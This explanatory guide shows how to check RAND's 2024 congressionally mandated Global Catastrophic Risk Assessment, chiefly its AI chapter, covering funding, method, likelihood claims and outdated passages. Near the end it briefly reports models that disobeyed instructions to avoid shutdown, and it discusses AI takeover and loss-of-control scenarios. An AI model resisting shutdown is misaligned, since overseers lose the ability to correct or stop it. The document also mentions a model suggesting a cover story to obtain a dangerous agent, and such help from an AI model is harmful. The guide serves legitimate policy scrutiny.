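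An assessor can use a true story without becoming an advocate if readers also learn how typical it is. Williams's arrest shows that facial recognition can lead police to jail an innocent person, but not how often this happens. An assessor who describes the arrest should also give the number of known cases and the number of searches police make, or say that nobody has counted them.

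## Checking a finished report: the catastrophic risk assessment required by the US Congress

A legislator's adviser seldom has time to redo an assessment, but can check one in an afternoon. The adviser should read the pages on sponsorship and method, the summary, and the chapter relevant to the bill, then look up the footnotes for the sentences politicians are most likely to quote. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* is a good test case because Congress required it by law. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) wrote it at RAND. The Narayanan cited here is Anu Narayanan, not the Princeton sceptic Arvind Narayanan. The report covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. An adviser who cares only about AI needs to read about 60 pages.

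### What Congress asked for

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* gave the Secretary of Homeland Security a year to send four congressional committees a report on threats that could seriously set back civilisation or cause human extinction, and requires a new report every ten years. On 31 October 2024, ten months after the deadline, RAND announced its assessment in a newsletter, *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024).

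The Act requires expert estimates of the total risk from all threats over the next 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences. It also requires an analysis of each of the most worrying threats, with separate estimates only "where reasonably feasible and credible". The report must also include a comprehensive list of threats, a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over ten years, and any recommendations for laws that would help the government assess such risks.

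RAND did only part of this. Willis and colleagues wrote that the Act had "narrowly identified" six threats, although the U.S. Code gives them as examples and requires a full list. RAND's summary and conclusions give no total for the next 30 years, and its recommendations propose no specific law. The legal duty belongs to the Secretary, who may have supplied the missing parts separately, so an adviser should ask the department about them first.

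RAND could have made a rough start on the total from figures in its own report. It puts the chance of a supervolcano eruption at 0.0067 per cent a year, or about 0.2 per cent over 30 years. It also quotes experts who gave a 3.4 per cent chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 and a 5 per cent chance of one caused by AI. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.998 × 0.966 × 0.95) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 per cent.

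This figure leaves out pandemics and climate change, and the risks are not independent, since AI could help to start a nuclear war. The experts may also have defined catastrophe differently from Congress. RAND had good reasons to distrust such a figure, but the Act made no exception for the total. RAND could have published it with those warnings.

### Seven questions and the verdicts

The table applies seven questions to RAND's treatment of AI. The page numbers refer to RAND's report.

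| Question | Verdict | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the scope, and who paid? | Partly clear: RAND names its sponsor but not its AI safety funder | iii–v, 1–2 |
| Can each main claim be traced to a primary study? | No: the two most reassuring claims lack proper support | 120, 125 |
| Could another team repeat the analysis? | It could repeat the search but not the choice of sources | 2, 145–155 |
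| Is likelihood stated in defined terms? | No: RAND defines "deep uncertainty" but gives no range | 21–22, 113, 125 |
| Are recommendations kept apart from findings? | Mostly, with a few exceptions in the AI chapter | 126–128, 142–143 |
| Is disagreement shown? | On the pace of progress, yes; on loss of control, barely | 120, 124–126 |
| What would change the conclusion? | RAND does not specify any evidence that would | 120, 125, 142 |

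The Act mentions "emerging technologies" but does not name AI, which the Department of Homeland Security included in its request to RAND. The department paid for the work through a research centre that RAND runs for it. Anyone who quotes the report should attribute it to RAND because, according to its opening pages, the results do not necessarily reflect the department's views. Even experts can miss this, as Pielke (2024) did when he wrote in *Global Existential Risks* that the department had published the assessment.

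### How RAND made the AI chapter

RAND lists Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop as its AI team. They reviewed existing literature and did not survey experts. On 11 September 2023, RAND searched academic databases for work published since January 2013. The AI searches returned 88 papers from one large database, 63 from another and 16 preprints, probably with some overlap. RAND also looked for government and policy documents.

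An appendix prints the academic search terms in full, so another team could repeat the searches. One list of terms, with words such as "famine" and "death toll", includes "morality" where RAND surely meant "mortality". The searches probably missed few papers on AI as a result. A bigger problem is that RAND does not record which papers the AI team kept or why it dropped the others. The chapter also cites news stories and at least one paper from January 2024, which the September search cannot have found.

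Kalra and Lathrop concluded that AI mainly makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". Malicious people could use it to cause a catastrophe, or it could influence important systems in ways nobody intended. For example, an AI system might wrongly report an incoming nuclear attack and lead a president to retaliate. The chapter applies the same reasoning to pandemics, environmental damage, the economy and infrastructure, then considers whether AI could take power from humanity.

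The assessment gives no probability of its own for any of these outcomes. Willis and colleagues explain that there is too little evidence for an estimate they would trust, and that structured surveys of experts "would likely fall short" for such new risks. They also thought that comparing the six threats by probability would hide how differently they arise.

These reasons apply to nuclear war too, since RAND writes that nobody can know its true probability. Yet the nuclear chapter has a table of other people's estimates, and the report's summary gives their range, from "negligible" to more than 80 per cent. The AI chapter mentions surveys with medians of 2 and 5 per cent, but the summary doesn't include them, so a legislator who reads only the summary will see no figure for AI.

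Researchers have since tried the methods that RAND did not use for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round survey in which 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues adapted an engineering method that examines the paths from a system to the harm it could cause. Neither paper proves that the resulting numbers would be accurate, but a future assessment could use both methods and report how much their results differ.

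### AI compared with supervolcanoes

Supervolcanoes make a useful comparison because geologists have a long record of them and still disagree about how often they erupt. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, each at least a hundred times the size of the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. They use deposits in rock and layers of sulphur in polar ice to estimate the average gap between eruptions. Their estimates range from 14,300 to 714,000 years, a fiftyfold difference. The newer estimates are shorter because researchers now allow for eruptions that left no surviving trace in the rock.

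RAND settled on an average of about 15,000 years between events. One of the recent studies has a 95 per cent interval of 5,200 to 48,000 years, which corresponds to a risk of about 0.06 to 0.6 per cent over 30 years. RAND gives this interval in the chapter but only a single figure in the summary, so an adviser should copy the interval into any briefing.

| | Supervolcanoes | AI | Could RAND have done better on AI? |
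|---|---|---|---|
| Past catastrophes | 47 known (p. 28) | None | No |
| Likelihood | About 1 in 15,000 a year (p. 36) | "Deeply uncertain" (p. 113) | Only by using experts' estimates |
| Deaths | Hundreds of millions to billions in the longer term (p. 39) | No estimate | Yes, for particular scenarios |
| Confidence in each type of consequence | Rated (pp. 37, 39) | Not rated | Yes |
| Trend over the next decade | Constant (p. 131) | "Increasing", but also too uncertain to determine (p. 131) | Yes, by choosing one answer |

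RAND estimated deaths from a supereruption despite poor evidence. It marked the estimate "low" confidence and explained that most available numbers were speculative, including some from scientists quoted on news sites. It could have given a similar low-confidence estimate for the scenario of an AI false alarm, since its nuclear chapter already estimates how many people a nuclear war would kill.

Kalra and Lathrop mistakenly call response and recovery "not applicable" to AI because they cannot say how a catastrophe would unfold. They had just described AI helping to cause pandemics and nuclear wars, and other chapters recommend faster vaccine development and food stockpiles. Those measures would help whether or not AI had contributed to the disaster.

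The RAND report by Willis and colleagues also nearly reverses two standard terms. Statisticians usually call chance variation "aleatory" uncertainty and missing knowledge "epistemic" uncertainty, and research can reduce only the epistemic kind. The report describes aleatory uncertainty as knowable and epistemic uncertainty as unknowable. A witness may correct an adviser who repeats these definitions at a hearing.

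### Tracing the claims politicians will quote

Opponents of AI regulation are most likely to quote page 125, where Kalra and Lathrop find "no compelling evidence" that AI could take power from humanity within 30 years. The footnote cites one work on AI consciousness and another on whether sudden jumps in language models' abilities are a mirage. Neither subject provides a 30-year forecast, and an AI system could cause a disaster without being conscious. Kalra and Lathrop report a lack of evidence, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for evidence of safety.

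The other reassuring claim, on page 120, has no footnote. Kalra and Lathrop write that, "in our view", the evidence is inadequate to suggest that AI would lead to global catastrophe "in the time frame of this report". They do not say whether they mean the ten years used for trends or the 30 years in the claim about losing power. Experts can reasonably give an opinion, and Kalra and Lathrop label theirs honestly, but a legislator should not present it as a research result.

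Some of the alarming evidence has problems too. On page 125, in the AI chapter, RAND reports that 80 people gave a 5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050, but does not name the study. The source is almost certainly the 2022 forecasting tournament, which RAND cites in its nuclear chapter. That chapter includes the superforecasters' lower estimates alongside the experts', but the AI chapter gives only the experts' figure.

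On biological weapons, the chapter reports that a language model suggested a cover story for obtaining a dangerous agent and a way to spread a toxin. It does not mention RAND's own trial from early 2024, which found no significant uplift. The chapter does warn that an attacker would need physical tools as well as information.

RAND sets out the arguments both for continued rapid progress in AI and for a slowdown, but it handles disagreement about AI takeover less well. It dismisses takeover scenarios as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles". On the next page it notes that hundreds of experts and public figures had called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority, but it does not explain why they took the risk more seriously than RAND did.

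RAND rightly puts its recommendations in the final chapter, but a few also appear earlier, including a statement that humans "must retain the ability" to change AI systems or undo their deployment. In the final chapter, RAND recommends more federally funded research on catastrophic risks. This follows from the gaps it found, but RAND does research for the federal government and could benefit from the money.

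### RAND's funders and its reply to critics

The department paid for the assessment, and nothing suggests that anyone else did. RAND as a whole also receives money from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records a gift of $10.5 million in October 2023, while RAND was working on the assessment. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could decide how to spend the gift and, according to Open Philanthropy, divided it among several programmes, including training in technology policy and a fund for research to inform policymakers.

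Open Philanthropy gave another $2.5 million in 2024, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025. Open Philanthropy separately gave $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. The four gifts total $21.5 million.

Critics connected the money to RAND's work on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) summarised Politico's reporting on this. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* reported that NIST was also urged to hold recipients of AI safety funding to normal scientific standards, amid questions about whether it planned to work with RAND. NIST replied that it had not decided anything.

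In September 2024, seven weeks before RAND released the assessment, Senator Ted Cruz wrote to Matheny, claiming that RAND apparently had "an outsized role" in drafting the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz also asked for a list of RAND's federal grants and contracts related to AI or misinformation, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024).

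RAND told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that its researchers had provided technical expertise because policymakers asked for it. Giving such advice is normal for a research organisation. But in that reply, RAND did not say whether donors influence which subjects it studies or whom it hires.

The AI chapter is weak evidence that the funder shaped the findings, because a donor worried about AI catastrophes is unlikely to have wanted RAND to find "no compelling evidence" of a takeover within 30 years. The problem is that the report didn't disclose two connections. The acknowledgements thank Matheny for advice on managing global risks but don't mention the gifts he controlled. The AI chapter calls the executive order "a step toward" safer AI but doesn't mention that RAND's staff had advised on it. A sentence on each connection would have let readers judge them.

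### What has changed since 2024

Some of the chapter is now out of date. Kalra and Lathrop described existing AI systems as limited to a single type of mental task, but one model can now write software, solve open mathematical problems and answer difficult questions about biology. They also reported a view that rapid progress might be "a passing phase". METR's measurements have since shown it continuing.

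The chapter relied on a 1989 paper about computer worms when it considered whether an AI system might resist being switched off. Researchers have since reported models that disobeyed instructions to avoid shutdown, although critics dispute what those experiments prove. Progress in AI has therefore weakened the claim about the next 30 years, which depended on the assumption that very capable AI was far off. But it has not shown that such AI would cause a catastrophe, so a new assessment should reconsider the question without assuming the opposite answer.

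The warning that information alone does not produce a weapon has held up better. The largest laboratory trial found that AI gave novices no overall benefit, but it used models from mid-2025.

The policy passages are also out of date. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the chapter calls the EU's AI Act "proposed", although it had become law before RAND published the report.

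Congress still required an assessment of these risks as of April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, §822*, but the next report is not due until December 2033. Ten years is a sensible interval for supervolcanoes, but the length of task AI can complete would double 33 times in that period at METR's latest rate of one doubling about every 3.6 months. A committee preparing an AI bill would have to request an update to the AI chapter much sooner, and could include the seven questions in its request to the department.
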